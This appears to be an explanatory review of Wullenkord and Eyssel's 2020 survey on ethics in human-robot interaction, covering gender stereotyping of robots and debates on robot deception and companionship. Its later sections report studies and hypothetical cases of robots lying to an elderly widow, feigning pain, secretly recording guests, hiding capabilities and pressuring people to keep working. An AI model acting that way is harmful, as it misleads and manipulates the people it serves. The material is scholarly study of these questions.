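# Ricarda Wullenkord and Friederike Eyssel on societal and ethical issues in human-robot interaction

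## What is the review, and what does it cover?

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots perceive, use and affect each other. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) dates the field's emergence to 2006, when its specialist conference began. Much of the field's work concerns social robots, which communicate with people through speech, gesture, facial expression or similar signals. Some of these are socially assistive robots, which help people mainly through social interaction, such as reminding, coaching or keeping them company, rather than through physical work such as lifting. One example is Paro, a robotic seal that some carers give to people with dementia.

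People tend to treat social robots as more than machines. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, as when the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner says it "got scared" of the stairs. A human-like cue is any feature of a robot's looks, voice or behaviour that invites this. Designers often add such cues deliberately, since a robot with a face and a voice is easier to approach. But a person who credits a robot with feelings may also trust it, confide in it or blame it in ways that its workings do not justify, and a good part of the ethical debate about social robots starts with this problem.

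*Societal and Ethical Issues in HRI* (Wullenkord and Eyssel, 2020) is a twelve-page survey of the social and ethical problems that robots raise, from job losses to deception, and of the guidelines meant to deal with them. Wullenkord and Eyssel, two psychologists at Bielefeld University in Germany, published it in August 2020 in *Current Robotics Reports*, a journal then in its first year.

### The two authors

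Wullenkord and Eyssel both came to the subject as experimenters. Eyssel has been a professor at Bielefeld University since 2015, according to the university, and runs a laboratory there. The laboratory's current themes, listed on the university's web page *Applied Social Psychology and Gender Research*, include ambivalent attitudes towards robots, what people disclose to robots, anthropomorphism, and how people sort robots into social categories. The group also studies sexism and sexual objectification among humans.

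Ricarda Wullenkord's experiments with Eyssel deal largely with imagined contact, a technique from research on prejudice. Participants imagine meeting a member of a group they feel uneasy about, which tends to reduce their anxiety and improve their attitudes. Wullenkord and Eyssel applied the technique to robots in *Improving attitudes towards social robots using imagined contact* (2014). In *Getting in touch* (2016), Wullenkord, Fraune and colleagues had people either meet NAO, a small humanoid robot, or only imagine meeting it, and either look at it or touch it. Nearly every kind of contact reduced negative emotions compared with no contact, but contact sometimes worsened the attitudes of participants who already felt negatively about robots.

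In a later experiment, *Imagine how to behave*, Wullenkord and Eyssel (2019) tested whether imagining an encounter with a robot helps most when the imagined task matches the real one. The theory was that people who imagine an encounter rehearse a script for it. When the tasks matched, participants rated the interaction more highly and behaved more socially towards the robot. They showed more social behaviours, but did not spend more total time on them once the analysis controlled for other variables. These findings are modest and carefully limited, and the 2020 survey is a very different kind of work.

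### How they made it

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Eyssel had the idea, Wullenkord searched the literature and wrote the first draft, and the two rewrote it together. Germany's Ministry of Education and Research funded the work through poliTE, a project on socially appropriate behaviour in assistance systems. The project list on Bielefeld University's staff page *Prof. Dr. Friederike Eyssel* shows that poliTE ran from November 2017 to October 2020, with Eyssel in charge of the part on social psychology. The survey came out about two months before the funding ended.

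The review is a narrative survey with no new data. The authors read widely, chose what seemed important and arranged it by theme. They say they concentrated on the previous five years, but they also include older landmarks such as Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s. They do not state which databases or search terms they used, or how they chose which papers to include. The only figures on the literature are Google Scholar counts, such as 14,500 results for "ethics and human-robot interaction", given to show how large the subject is. The paper cites 138 works in about six pages of text, so most get a sentence or less.

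Abbo and colleagues, by contrast, published their search query, which they ran on four databases on a single day in March 2024. It returned 2,079 records, and 734 remained after filtering and the removal of duplicates. Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts against written criteria, which left 57 papers, and then read the full texts they could obtain, which left 43. Readers can dispute any of these steps, and they can also count what the papers cover. Of the 43 papers, 24 dealt with healthcare and 25 reported an empirical study, and their authors all worked in North America or Western Europe.

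Wullenkord and Eyssel's survey of societal and ethical issues in human-robot interaction is good evidence that scholars have raised a given worry, and a quick way to find out who raised it and who disagreed. It is not evidence of how often the feared harm happens, or of whether the worry is common among researchers or held by only one philosopher. For example, when they report that some scholars expect robots to replace human caregivers, they show that the argument has been made. Experiments and field studies are needed to test whether it is right.

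### General issues, and a slip in the numbers

Wullenkord and Eyssel begin with issues that apply to robots of every kind. They then discuss problems specific to human-robot interaction, followed by especially sensitive uses, and finish with ethical frameworks and guidelines.

Wullenkord and Eyssel begin by arguing that sales of domestic and entertainment robots are still small compared with sales of industrial robots, which they put at 154 million units in 2018 in China alone. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry body whose yearbook they cite, reported 154,032. Their figure is a thousand times too high, as is their total of 371.5 million for the fifteen largest markets, since IFR's *Worldwide distribution of industrial robots* (2019) lists only 422,271 installations for the whole world. The error reverses the comparison. They also report sales of 12.2 million personal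 and domestic robots and 4.1 million entertainment robots that year, so the household market was already far larger in units than the industrial one. The ethical discussion doesn't depend on these figures, and if anything the correct ones make robots in the home a more pressing subject.

The first part then describes how robots can spare workers heavy tasks, search disaster sites that rescuers cannot enter, assist surgeons, and ease the load on care staff. Wullenkord and Eyssel contrast these benefits with the fears that robots will take jobs and that too much help will leave people unable or unwilling to do simple things for themselves. They consider it less ethically important whether people accept a robot or find it easy to use.

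Most of the other general problems are ELS issues, the ethical, legal and societal issues that robots raise. (Wullenkord and Eyssel expand the abbreviation as "ethical, legal and security issues", which is narrower than the usual meaning.) They single out liability when a robot malfunctions, privacy and data security, consent, and the robot's autonomy. These issues overlap. A robot moving through a shopping centre may record passers-by who haven't noticed it and so have had no chance to agree or refuse. If someone then hacks the robot, security becomes a problem too, and soon liability does as well.

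### The two meta-challenges

Wullenkord and Eyssel tie this list together with two "meta-challenges", uncertainty and responsibility, which they take from *Gathering Expert Opinions for Social Robots' Ethical, Legal, and Societal Concerns* (Fosch-Villaronga, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux, 2020). These came out of four workshops at robotics conferences between 2015 and 2017, with 43 participants, including the three moderators. The organisers invited engineers, lawyers, psychologists, philosophers and others to submit papers, and chose participants by the relevance of their abstracts.

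The workshop format varied. In 2015 and 2017, participants presented their ideas and then discussed remedies. At the two 2016 workshops, in Barcelona and Yokohama, participants received a booklet beforehand with three cases: an assistive robot for older adults, a robot for cognitive therapy and a flying robot for care. They spent the first half of the session collecting problems on sticky notes and the second half collecting recommendations. The organisers sorted the results into five themes: privacy and security, legal uncertainty, autonomy and agency, employment, and the replacement of human contact.

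The organisers saw uncertainty and responsibility as difficulties common to all five. Some of the uncertainty was legal. When asked which law governs a social robot, participants pointed to European rules on general product safety, defective products, medical devices and radio equipment, and conceded that the answer would depend on the robot and where it was used. A clinic buying a therapy robot at the time could not easily have known which of these rules it had to satisfy.

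On responsibility, participants wanted duties clearly divided among developers, manufacturers, the institutions that adopt robots, maintenance staff and end users. They thought the end user's share mattered particularly where the robot learns from that person. If such a robot spends months adjusting to one patient and then does something harmful, its behaviour comes partly from the patient's habits, and no one programmed the final result. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues nonetheless hold that designers should not escape responsibility merely because a robot departs from their intentions.

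The authors say they recorded the 2016 sessions but did not transcribe them or analyse them systematically, and they ask readers to treat the result as a position paper that includes their own views. They also suspected that participants were well disposed towards healthcare robots because they worked in or near the field.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues use "uncertainty" broadly, to include disagreement about what privacy means and ignorance of how robots will affect employment. Wullenkord and Eyssel reduce it to users' uncertainty about laws and regulations. They also credit the workshop paper with the claim that the two meta-challenges affect every ethical issue in the literature, but Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues refer to the five themes from their workshops. The distinction is still useful for sorting problems, though it is a summary of what some specialists worried about in those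 years, not a tested theory.

### Can a robot be to blame?

Wullenkord and Eyssel also discuss whether a robot could bear any of the responsibility. They start from Asimov's fictional "Laws of Robotics", under which a robot must prevent harm to humans, obey orders that cause no harm, and protect itself where the first two duties allow. A robot under these laws would sometimes have to refuse an order, so it would need some way to tell when refusal is right.

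Wullenkord and Eyssel report disagreement about whether a machine could ever be a moral agent, and do not resolve it. Some scholars they cite deny the possibility under any circumstances. The psychological findings are more interesting, because people make moral judgements about robots however that debate is settled. In the studies they cite, people hold robots accountable for their actions to a certain degree, and some participants apply the same moral norms to robots as to humans. Jaime Banks argues that people can perceive a robot as a moral agent regardless of how autonomous it actually is. But Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2018 that people dislike machines making moral decisions at all.

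These results are compatible because they concern different questions. A person can refuse to let a machine decide who receives treatment and still feel that the machine did wrong after it has decided badly. The authors conclude only that perceived moral agency shapes what people expect of a robot. They do not pursue the possibility that blaming the robot lets its manufacturer avoid blame.

### The narrower parts

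The second part of the survey covers problems specific to HRI, chiefly discrimination, dehumanisation and deception. It adds that socially assistive robots have to respect social norms, weigh competing obligations and earn trust without manipulating anyone. Wullenkord and Eyssel also examine research practice in their own field. HRI researchers often run Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe acts by itself, and participants who learn the truth afterwards may feel foolish.

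Wullenkord and Eyssel discuss robot rights only briefly. They distinguish a moral agent, which can do right or wrong, from a moral patient, which can be wronged, and note that scholars have asked whether a robot might be either. They consider the topic large enough for its own review and list further reading, including David Gunkel's book *Robot Rights*.

The third part of the review classes war robots and sex robots as sensitive uses but covers both in a few lines, largely by pointing to the work of the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Nearly all of that part is about care, especially the care of older people, as one might expect from a project on assistance systems. The last part collects ethical codes and evaluation tools and discusses whether programmers could build ethics into robots directly.

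### What later authors took from it

Two later papers give some idea of how colleagues have used the survey. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (Rosén, Billing and colleagues, 2021), a short conference abstract on the ethics of HRI experiments, cites it three times. Two of the citations are reasonable. One supports the claim that HRI research raises ethical challenges of its own, and the other gives the survey as an example of robot ethics that the field should turn into research practice. The third is for the statement that many results show participants reacting to emotions in a robot. The survey offers only thin support for this, because Wullenkord and Eyssel treat empathy mainly through philosophical argument and report no experiments on robots that display emotion. That evidence is in the individual studies Rosén and colleagues describe, such as one in which people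 changed their behaviour according to whether a robot looked happy, sad or neutral.

The 2025 paper by Abbo and colleagues, in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, cites the survey once. Abbo and colleagues wanted to study values that arise from the interaction between a person and a robot, such as autonomy or fairness. They cite the survey and two other works to show that researchers had already explored the values of stakeholders, such as roboticists, healthcare workers and teachers. This description fits the survey rather loosely, because Wullenkord and Eyssel recommend consulting stakeholders but spend many more lines on deception, emotional attachment and the loss of human contact. These three issues arise from interaction and also appear on Abbo and colleagues' own list. Abbo and colleagues could not have included the survey in their sample of 43 papers, because their criteria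 excluded literature reviews.

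## Does a robot's design lead people to stereotype it?

Stereotyping means judging an individual, or here a robot, by beliefs about the social group it seems to belong to. Wullenkord and Eyssel cover it under discrimination, where they make two distinct claims in four sentences. The first is that robots may discriminate against people. Humans program robots, so robots may pick up human biases, and a police robot deciding whether to use force, perhaps deadly force, could show the same racial bias as human officers. The second is that robots' appearance may embody discrimination, because their design is commonly Eurocentric or "overly feminized". They also cite Robert Sparrow's argument that, because people see robots as slaves, it might be highly problematic to build one that resembles an ethnic group whose members were once enslaved.

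Wullenkord and Eyssel offer little support for these claims. They take the remark about feminized design from a code of ethics that Laurel Riek and Don Howard proposed in 2014, not from a count of robots. They also cite none of their own work, although Eyssel had by then published several experiments on gender and robots. The survey's focus on recent work would explain leaving out an experiment from 2012, but not two others from 2017 and 2019. The survey also omits a 2013 paper called "It Don't Matter If You're Black or White", which is in Exaly's online list *friederike eyssel publications by year*.

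### From a haircut to a job

According to *Cobbler Stick With Your Reads*, a paper on gendered robots (Neuteboom and de Graaf, 2021), people form a first impression from appearance, use it to sort what they see into a social category, and then apply that category's stereotypes. Someone might notice a robot's long hair, think of the robot as female, assume that it is gentle, and conclude that it would be better at looking after children than at repairing a bicycle. Psychologists measure the traits people infer as agency, which covers traits stereotypically assigned to men, such as assertiveness and dominance, and communion, which covers traits stereotypically assigned to women, such as warmth and caring.

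Eyssel and Frank Hegel tested this sequence in *(S)he's Got the Look* (2012). They recruited 60 students, 30 men and 30 women, and asked them to evaluate "modern technologies of the future", according to Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot*. The students saw pictures of the head of Flobi, a robot with exchangeable hair and lip parts. One version had longer hair and slightly curved lips, and the other had shorter hair and straight lips. The students rated how well each of 24 traits, 12 for agency and 12 for communion, described the robot, and how likely they would be to use it for tasks such as guarding the house or preparing meals.

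Students gave the short-haired robot more agentic traits and the long-haired one more communal traits, and they thought each was better suited to tasks stereotypically associated with its apparent gender. Pacific Standard reports that they considered the short-haired robot a better choice for repairing technical devices, and the Mind Hacks blog post *sexism affects robots* (2012) adds that people wanted its help with mathematical tasks.

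A robot's hair has no bearing on whether it can repair anything, so the students were clearly inferring ability from an irrelevant cue. But they had almost nothing else to go on. Someone who has watched a robot drop a screwdriver has better evidence of its ability than its hair, and may well use that evidence.

Eyssel and Hegel saw a dilemma for designers. A robot that fits users' expectations may be easier to use because people feel they already know what it is for. Designers could instead build robots that defy stereotypes, such as a feminine robot that repairs appliances, to avoid confirming the belief that repairs are men's work.

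Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people respond better to a robot whose gender fits the stereotype of its task. *(Hu)man-Like Robots* (Roesler, Heuring and Onnasch, 2023) cites one in which people accepted healthcare and security robots more readily when the robot's name and voice matched the gender usually associated with the job. In a 2017 study by Natalia Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel, 120 people worked with a NAO robot on tasks from stereotypically male or female academic fields. They were more willing to have further contact with the robot when its gender did not match the field.

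### Body shape, and the predictions that failed

A designer can leave hair off a robot, but a humanoid torso always has some shape. *Shape it* (Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse, 2017) therefore varied the torso in a drawing of the humanoid robot Meka M1. The male version had a waist nine-tenths as wide as its hips. The female version had shoulders a fifth narrower and a waist half as wide as its hips, far narrower than a real woman's. Eighty-three people rated the drawings, and 107 took part in a replication, *The (fe)male robot* (Bernotat, Eyssel and Sachse, 2019).

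In the replication, participants judged the female-shaped robot more communal and preferred it for stereotypically female tasks. They also trusted it more, both cognitively (relying on its abilities) and affectively (feeling comfortable with it). Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants judged both shapes equally agentic and equally suited to stereotypically male tasks.

The result for cognitive trust is also odd, since the stereotype is that men are more competent. In *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022), a review of research on robot gender, Perugia and Lisy write that the result contradicted the researchers' assumptions in both studies. The 2019 abstract, however, lists it among the confirmed hypotheses. Perhaps the result surprised the researchers in the first study, and they then predicted it for the second.

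Participants' sexist attitudes and their wish to give socially acceptable answers also influenced their impressions. That wish is a problem for the method, because people asked directly whether a curvy robot should cook can guess what the question is about. Bernotat and colleagues warn of the risks of gendered robots and advise designers to choose a robot's gender with its effects in mind.

### What happens beyond pictures

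Perugia and Lisy searched five databases and narrowed 553 papers to 35, with 3,902 participants in total. They kept only experiments that gave the same humanoid robot at least two genders, for example by changing its voice or name, so that differences between two machines could not explain the results. The robot's gender by itself affected 22 of the 132 outcomes measured. It did not by itself affect any of the 15 measures of liking, the ten of competence or the eight of acceptance. Where gender did have an effect, people mostly judged the robot in line with stereotypes.

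Perugia and Lisy note that these effects came mostly from studies using pictures. Only three of the 35 papers in their review used still pictures, and Eyssel is an author of all three (the experiment with Hegel and the two on body shape). Every main effect the review lists on communal traits, agentic traits and suitability for gendered tasks comes from these three papers. The review's best-known conclusion therefore depends largely on 250 of its 3,902 participants.

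Perugia and Lisy add newer studies at the end, with mixed results. One study found that the apparent gender of the robot Furhat affected how agentic people thought it was, but not how communal they thought it was. Neuteboom and de Graaf found that a robot's gender had no significant effect on either perception.

People may still stereotype a robot when it is in the room with them. In *Keep an Eye on the Task!* (Kuchenbrandt, Häring and colleagues, 2014), which Eyssel co-wrote, 73 people sat opposite a NAO robot at a touch-screen table. The robot was called either Nero, with a low voice, or Nera, with a higher one. It told participants where to put 15 objects, either tools for a toolbox or accessories for a sewing box. Some of its instructions were deliberately wrong, so participants had to decide when to ignore them.

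Participants recognised the robot's intended gender, but it had no significant main effect on any outcome, whereas the task did. People made about three errors with the sewing box and 1.8 with the toolbox. After the sewing task they found the robot more machine-like and were less willing to accept its help in future (3.69 against 5.09 on a seven-point scale). The actions were the same in both conditions and participants found the sewing task slightly easier, so difficulty does not explain these differences. Participants seem to have stereotyped the work rather than the robot. With only eight to ten people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of robot gender.

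Many of the other null results are harder to interpret. Thirteen of the 35 papers in Perugia and Lisy's review included no check of whether participants noticed the robot's intended gender. If they did not notice it, we can learn little from the experiment about the effects of a robot's gender.

Perugia and Lisy conclude that gender is more harmful than useful as a design feature, since it encourages stereotyping without making people like or accept the robot more. The claim about liking and acceptance has exceptions. In one of the newer studies they describe, customers were more satisfied with a female service robot than with a male one. The claim about harm assumes that users carry their judgements of robots over to women and men, since thinking a robot unfit to repair a bicycle doesn't harm the robot. Perugia and Lisy list whether users do this as a question that researchers still need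 to study.

### A larger test in 2026

Grassini, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026), in *The Influence of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception*, returned to pictures with a larger sample and a preregistered plan. They analysed answers from 314 people recruited online. Each person saw a picture of one robot, masculine or feminine, made with an image generator. Some also read that the robot was decisive and self-confident, others read that it was kind and aware of feelings, and the rest read no description. Participants then rated how well the robot suited five masculine tasks, such as repairing a bike or performing surgery, and five feminine ones, such as caring for a child or providing therapy.

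For masculine tasks, participants rated the masculine robot at 4.78 on a seven-point scale and the feminine robot at 4.29. For feminine tasks, both scored 4.06. The robot's described personality also made a difference only for masculine tasks. Neither appearance nor personality had a significant effect on trust and acceptance, which agrees with Perugia and Lisy. People found the robot somewhat more human-like when its described personality fitted its apparent gender, although all human-likeness scores were low.

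Grassini and colleagues found a difference between robots on masculine tasks but not on feminine ones. Bernotat and colleagues found the reverse, and only Eyssel and Hegel found differences on both.

Grassini and colleagues offer several explanations. People may think of robots as male by default, so a masculine body strengthens an impression they already have, while a feminine body conflicts with it. The robots in their study may also have looked too mechanical, since Parlangeli and others had found that feminine robots seemed better suited to feminine tasks only when they looked highly human. The second explanation fits poorly with the body-shape studies, which found the effect with a drawing of the Meka M1, a robot that Roesler and colleagues class as only moderately human-like.

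Their third explanation concerns the tasks. Repairing a bike means much the same to everyone, but "providing therapy" could mean many things, and people may have doubted that any robot could do it. The null result would then reflect doubts about machines and be weak evidence about gender stereotyping. The effects may also be small and vary with the cue, the tasks and the sample.

In the pictures, the feminine robot had pink accents and the masculine one had broad shoulders, and the two also differed in posture and facial expression. If people preferred the masculine robot as a house guard, its shoulders might be part of the reason, whatever gender they assigned to it. Grassini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that videos or real robots might have produced different results.

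### Are humanoid robots mostly feminized?

The evidence on humanoid robots suggests the opposite. Roesler and colleagues took 15 pictures from the ABOT database, a catalogue of 251 robots with ratings of how human they look. They made every robot grey and white and removed the logos. 82 people, half German speakers and half English, rated each robot from 0 (male) to 100 (female). Ten robots were rated significantly male and none significantly female. The more human a robot looked, the more male it seemed. The least human-like group averaged 47.8, close to neutral, and the most human-like averaged 34.4.

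German speakers did not differ significantly from English speakers, even though the German word for robot is grammatically masculine. In a second study, 111 Germans named four robots that had seemed neutral. About half the names described a function, such as "helper", while 17% were male and 4% were female.

Roesler and colleagues had tried to avoid robots with obvious gender markers such as haircuts or make-up, so their set was unlikely to include overtly feminine robots. Another set of ratings of ABOT robots, ROBO-GAP, provides a partial check. People rated masculinity, femininity and neutrality separately, and several robots that looked male on the single scale were rated neutral, including all three of the moderately human-like ones. Even so, when people in that study saw a robot as gendered, they more often saw it as masculine. Arms and legs were associated with masculinity, and surface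 features such as long hair or eyelashes with femininity. The robot eNuvo was rated feminine in ROBO-GAP, where it appeared in its original metallic pink, and male after Roesler and colleagues had turned it grey.

People may also hear robot voices as male by default. When Kuchenbrandt and colleagues tested voices for their NAO robot, 98% of listeners heard the chosen male voice as male, but only 61% heard the chosen female voice as female.

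"Overly feminized" is therefore wrong as a general description of humanoid robots. It fits voice assistants better, since critics have long objected to their mostly high-pitched voices, and it may fit particular robots with painted lips and narrow waists. Because people tend to see robots as male by default, designers cannot reliably make a robot neutral by leaving off hair, lips and colour, and this approach is less likely to work the more human the robot's body is.

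### Race, and robots that discriminate

Cues could lead people to assign a robot a race in the same way. Roesler and colleagues cite research showing that, after gender, race and ethnicity are the social categories people most readily treat as natural. Kuchenbrandt and colleagues refer to earlier work in which a robot's name was enough to suggest an ethnic group, so the cue need not be skin colour.

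If people sort robots this way, the review's complaint about Eurocentric design is in tension with Sparrow's argument about slavery. Making all robots look white excludes most of the world, but making servant robots look Black may evoke slavery. A robot with no human colouring might avoid both problems, provided people don't take a white plastic shell to represent a white person. The strength of Sparrow's objection depends on how readily people see a robot as having a race, and on whether they think of it as a slave rather than an appliance. Wullenkord and Eyssel report no experiments on either point.

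Their police example needs different evidence, because all the experiments above measure how people judge robots. To test whether a robot discriminates, researchers would have to show it the same situation many times, changing only the apparent race of the person in front of it, and compare its responses. Wullenkord and Eyssel describe no such test. They are right that a robot can pick up bias from the people who make it, but it could also learn bias from records of past police decisions, even if everyone who worked on it was fair.

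## Do human-like robots deceive people, and what do people reveal to them?

The cues that lead people to give a robot a gender can also lead them to think that it likes them. Wullenkord and Eyssel ask whether a relationship with a robot is inherently deceptive, since the robot can only simulate the connection that two people might have. They report that some researchers accept deception when it makes the user feel good or comfortable, while others consider it ethically problematic in every case.

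The roboticist Ronald Arkin is more permissive about deception by robots. With Jaeeun Shim, he distinguishes deception that serves the robot from deception that serves someone else, such as deceiving a patient who has just made a mistake to cheer them up. Robert and Linda Sparrow are stricter, as are Noel and Amanda Sharkey, who see such deception as an affront to older people's dignity. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) summarize the Sparrows' argument that people want others to care about them, a robot cannot care about anyone, and people have a moral duty to see the world accurately. On this view, a robot can satisfy the wish to be cared about only by giving its user a false belief that the user ought not to hold.

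The duty to see the world accurately is the easiest step to doubt, but the first step can also be challenged. Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley point out that we want a nurse to treat patients well even when she feels nothing for them, and we don't insist that her feelings match her manner. If good behaviour is what patients need from a nurse, it may also be what they need from a robot. The Sparrows could answer that people want more from a companion than from a nurse.

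Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, agrees that robots cannot be friends in Aristotle's sense, in which each friend wishes the other well and knows that the other does the same. But Coeckelbergh doubts that a robot's friendliness is therefore deceptive. He argues that calling it deception assumes the robot creates a virtual world opposed to the real one, which it need not do. For example, a man who says good night to his robot dog may know that it is a robot.

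Coeckelbergh also argues that empathy requires vulnerability mirroring, his term for two people each recognising that the other's body can be injured like their own. A designer who wants users to empathise with a robot would then have to make it seem vulnerable, perhaps by having it whimper when dropped. Wullenkord and Eyssel note that this may also be deceptive, because a robot is not vulnerable in the way a person is. Berzuk and colleagues cite studies in which people do express sympathy for robots in distress. Either those people are mistaken about the robot's vulnerability, or sympathy requires less than Coeckelbergh thinks.

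### A robot that says it missed you

Wullenkord and Eyssel suggest judging case by case whether a robot's behaviour counts as deception and, if it does, whether the deception is necessary or beneficial for the person.

Suppose a widower comes home from hospital and his robot says, "I missed you." Whether this is deception depends on what he takes it to mean. He believes something false if he has dementia and thinks the robot has been lonely, but not if he hears the words as a stock greeting.

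In that second case the deception is hardly necessary, since "Welcome back, you've been away for three days" would greet him just as well. It may still be beneficial because it might cheer him up, though it might also make him reluctant to leave the robot alone when his daughter invites him to stay. The test doesn't specify how to weigh these effects or who should weigh them. Because either necessity *or* benefit is sufficient, even a small pleasure could be enough to pass. The Sparrows would reject the greeting as soon as it had produced the false belief.

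*Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a 2025 systematic review by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, describes an experiment by Katie Winkle and colleagues in which a robot coached people through exercises. In one version the robot said it was pleased to meet and work with the person, in another it claimed to share the person's exercise preferences, and in a third it made no social conversation. People did significantly more voluntary repetitions with the first two versions than with the third. Most participants thought the robot was either not deceptive or deceptive but acceptable.

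This is a real benefit, but both talkative robots made false claims about themselves, since a robot has no exercise preferences either. The comparison doesn't show whether honest encouragement would have worked as well.

Anouk van Maris and colleagues studied the risk of attachment among 14 older adults who interacted with a robot that displayed emotions. Most formed little attachment to it, but a few were strongly attached from the start and remained so. Participants said they would miss the robot whether or not they were strongly attached. The sample was too small to estimate how common strong attachment is.

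### Four levels of deception

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, propose a scale based on whether a machine claims human likeness, agency or selfhood. Agency here means pursuing goals independently, not the assertive traits that stereotype researchers call agency. Selfhood adds feelings, desires and a lasting identity.

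| Level | What the machine claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A delivery robot that does not speak |
| 1 | Human likeness, with reminders that it is a machine | A service robot that says "I am just a robot" |
| 2 | Agency as well, without correcting the user | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" |
| 3 | Selfhood | A robot that says "I will miss you if you die" |

Babel and colleagues want Level 1 to be the standard for most uses. They would allow Level 2 for a strong reason, such as helping children learn, and Level 3 only in rare emergencies, such as talking someone out of suicide. They would not allow the widower's robot to make a Level 3 claim in an everyday greeting.

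The boundary between the top two levels is hard to draw. A machine that says "I believe in you!" is claiming a belief, which the framework defines as Level 3. The phrase could be read as just an idiom, but so could "I missed you." The scale sorts machines by what they claim, while Wullenkord and Eyssel's first question also depends on the listener. A designer needs to consider both, because some users may take literally a phrase that others hear as an idiom.

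### Must the designer intend the false belief?

Babel and colleagues define deception as a deliberate act to make someone believe something known to be untrue. Yet they also count human-like design as deception when the designer doesn't intend to deceive. These claims contradict each other, because someone who gives a robot large eyes because they look appealing has not tried to make anyone believe anything.

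The disagreement matters less once designers know how a robot affects users. Babel and colleagues accuse designers of a "sin of omission" when they treat human likeness as decoration and ignore its effect on users. If trials show that users think a robot is lonely, and the company sells it unchanged, the company can no longer call that belief an accident. If the company doesn't yet know about the effect, negligence seems a fairer charge than deception.

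Henrik Skaug Sætra, who also writes on robot deception, thinks ethics should focus on the person deceived rather than the deceiver. That makes sense for judging harm, since the widower is equally mistaken whatever the designer intended, but intention still matters for blame. Esposito and colleagues hold that a robot is only an instrument and cannot itself deceive, so its developers are responsible for the consequences.

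### Does it help to say that it is a machine?

Sætra separates full deception, in which someone believes a robot is a person or an animal, from partial deception, in which someone knows it is a machine but subconsciously reacts as if it were alive. A clear notice can correct full deception, but Berzuk and colleagues argue that it cannot be relied on to correct partial deception, because robots trigger social instincts that people have from infancy. They compare this with the bonds viewers form with film characters they know are fictional. In law and medicine, informed consent requires people to understand and absorb information as well as receive it. On Berzuk and colleagues' view, even a well-informed user may be unable to act on what they know.

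Berzuk and colleagues support this with an experiment in which people did menial tasks and could quit at any time. Whenever someone tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. But many participants thought the robot was broken or mistaken, so they did not take it for a wise companion. The experiment is better evidence that a robot can put pressure on people than that it deceives them. Berzuk and colleagues cite it elsewhere as an example of staged research that exaggerates what robots can do.

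The comparison with films is also a reason not to call every such reaction deception, since nobody thinks a director has deceived an audience by making it cry. But unlike a film, a robot can respond to people and make requests, and its maker may profit from the bond. When the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, removed erotic conversation in 2023, users who presumably knew that Replika was software were so upset that the company posted information about suicide prevention.

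Berzuk and colleagues compare robot makers to bars, which have a legal duty to protect customers because they profit from selling a product that lowers inhibitions. Robot makers might owe users a similar duty. Berzuk and colleagues also advise designers to be as open as possible and to limit false impressions to matters that have little effect on the user's decision to consent. By that standard, a robot's smile may be harmless, but it is harmful to give users the false impression that the robot can keep a secret.

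### What people think of robot deception

The philosopher John Danaher divides robot deception into three types. A robot may misrepresent the outside world, suggest that it has an ability or feeling that it lacks, or hide an ability that it has. He considers the third type the worst. If a robot turns its painted eyes away while filming through a camera in the side of its head, people let down their guard because it appears to be looking away.

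*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) reports an experiment on whether ordinary people agree. Each of 498 participants read one of three stories. In the first, a care robot told an elderly woman that her dead husband was still alive. In the second, a robot moving a heavy object with a colleague pretended to be in pain. In the third, a housekeeping robot in a rented home secretly recorded the guests. Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100.

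| Story | Mean approval | Mean deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about the dead husband | +22.7 | 62.4 |
| Pretended pain | −39.3 | 60.4 |
| Secret recording | −74.6 | 78.3 |

People found the first two about equally deceptive but approved only of the lie about the husband, which many justified as sparing the woman's feelings or preventing harm. This fits Wullenkord and Eyssel's second question better than the strict view that deception is always wrong. But the experiment used only one story for each type of deception, so it doesn't prove that people accept lies about the world more readily than pretended feelings. The lie comforted a widow, while the pretended pain didn't obviously benefit anyone. People might also have approved of a robot that feigned affection to comfort the same widow.

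In the recording story, where the robot served someone else, 111 participants named the owner or manager of the property as a deceiver. In each of the other two stories, at least three-quarters of participants thought that nobody but the robot had deceived anyone.

Esposito and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of deliberate deception by robots, which measured the effects on the people deceived rather than on people reading about someone else's robot. Trust fell when a robot gave wrong advice in a memory game, blamed its human partner for its own mistake, or lied about police during a simulated drive. But participants rated a friendly exercise coach more trustworthy than a neutral one, perhaps because many did not regard its friendliness as deceptive, whereas people recognised the lies in the other three cases.

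The studies measured such different things that Esposito and colleagues could not combine the results statistically, and one study supplied 1,565 of the 2,663 participants. Still, the studies are evidence against any simple claim that kind lies build trust. The organisers of *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026), a workshop at the IEEE RO-MAN robotics conference in August, suggested that white lies and deliberate errors can foster trust and improve therapy. In Shim and Arkin's test of well-meant deception, 34 people with an average age of 69 did a task combining thought and movement while a robot responded happily even to repeated mistakes. The participants found the task less taxing but performed no better.

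### Do robots replace human company?

A pleasant illusion could still do harm by taking up time people would otherwise spend with each other. Wullenkord and Eyssel report the fear that society will hand lonely people over to robots, and they treat this as a form of dehumanisation. Maartje de Graaf argues more broadly that where robots are common, people may lose social skills and become less willing to put up with the difficulties of real relationships.

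Few people live with a social robot yet, so the best recent evidence comes from chatbots, which lack a body but can simulate affection at length. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most companion users must have had one too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companions entirely replace human friends.

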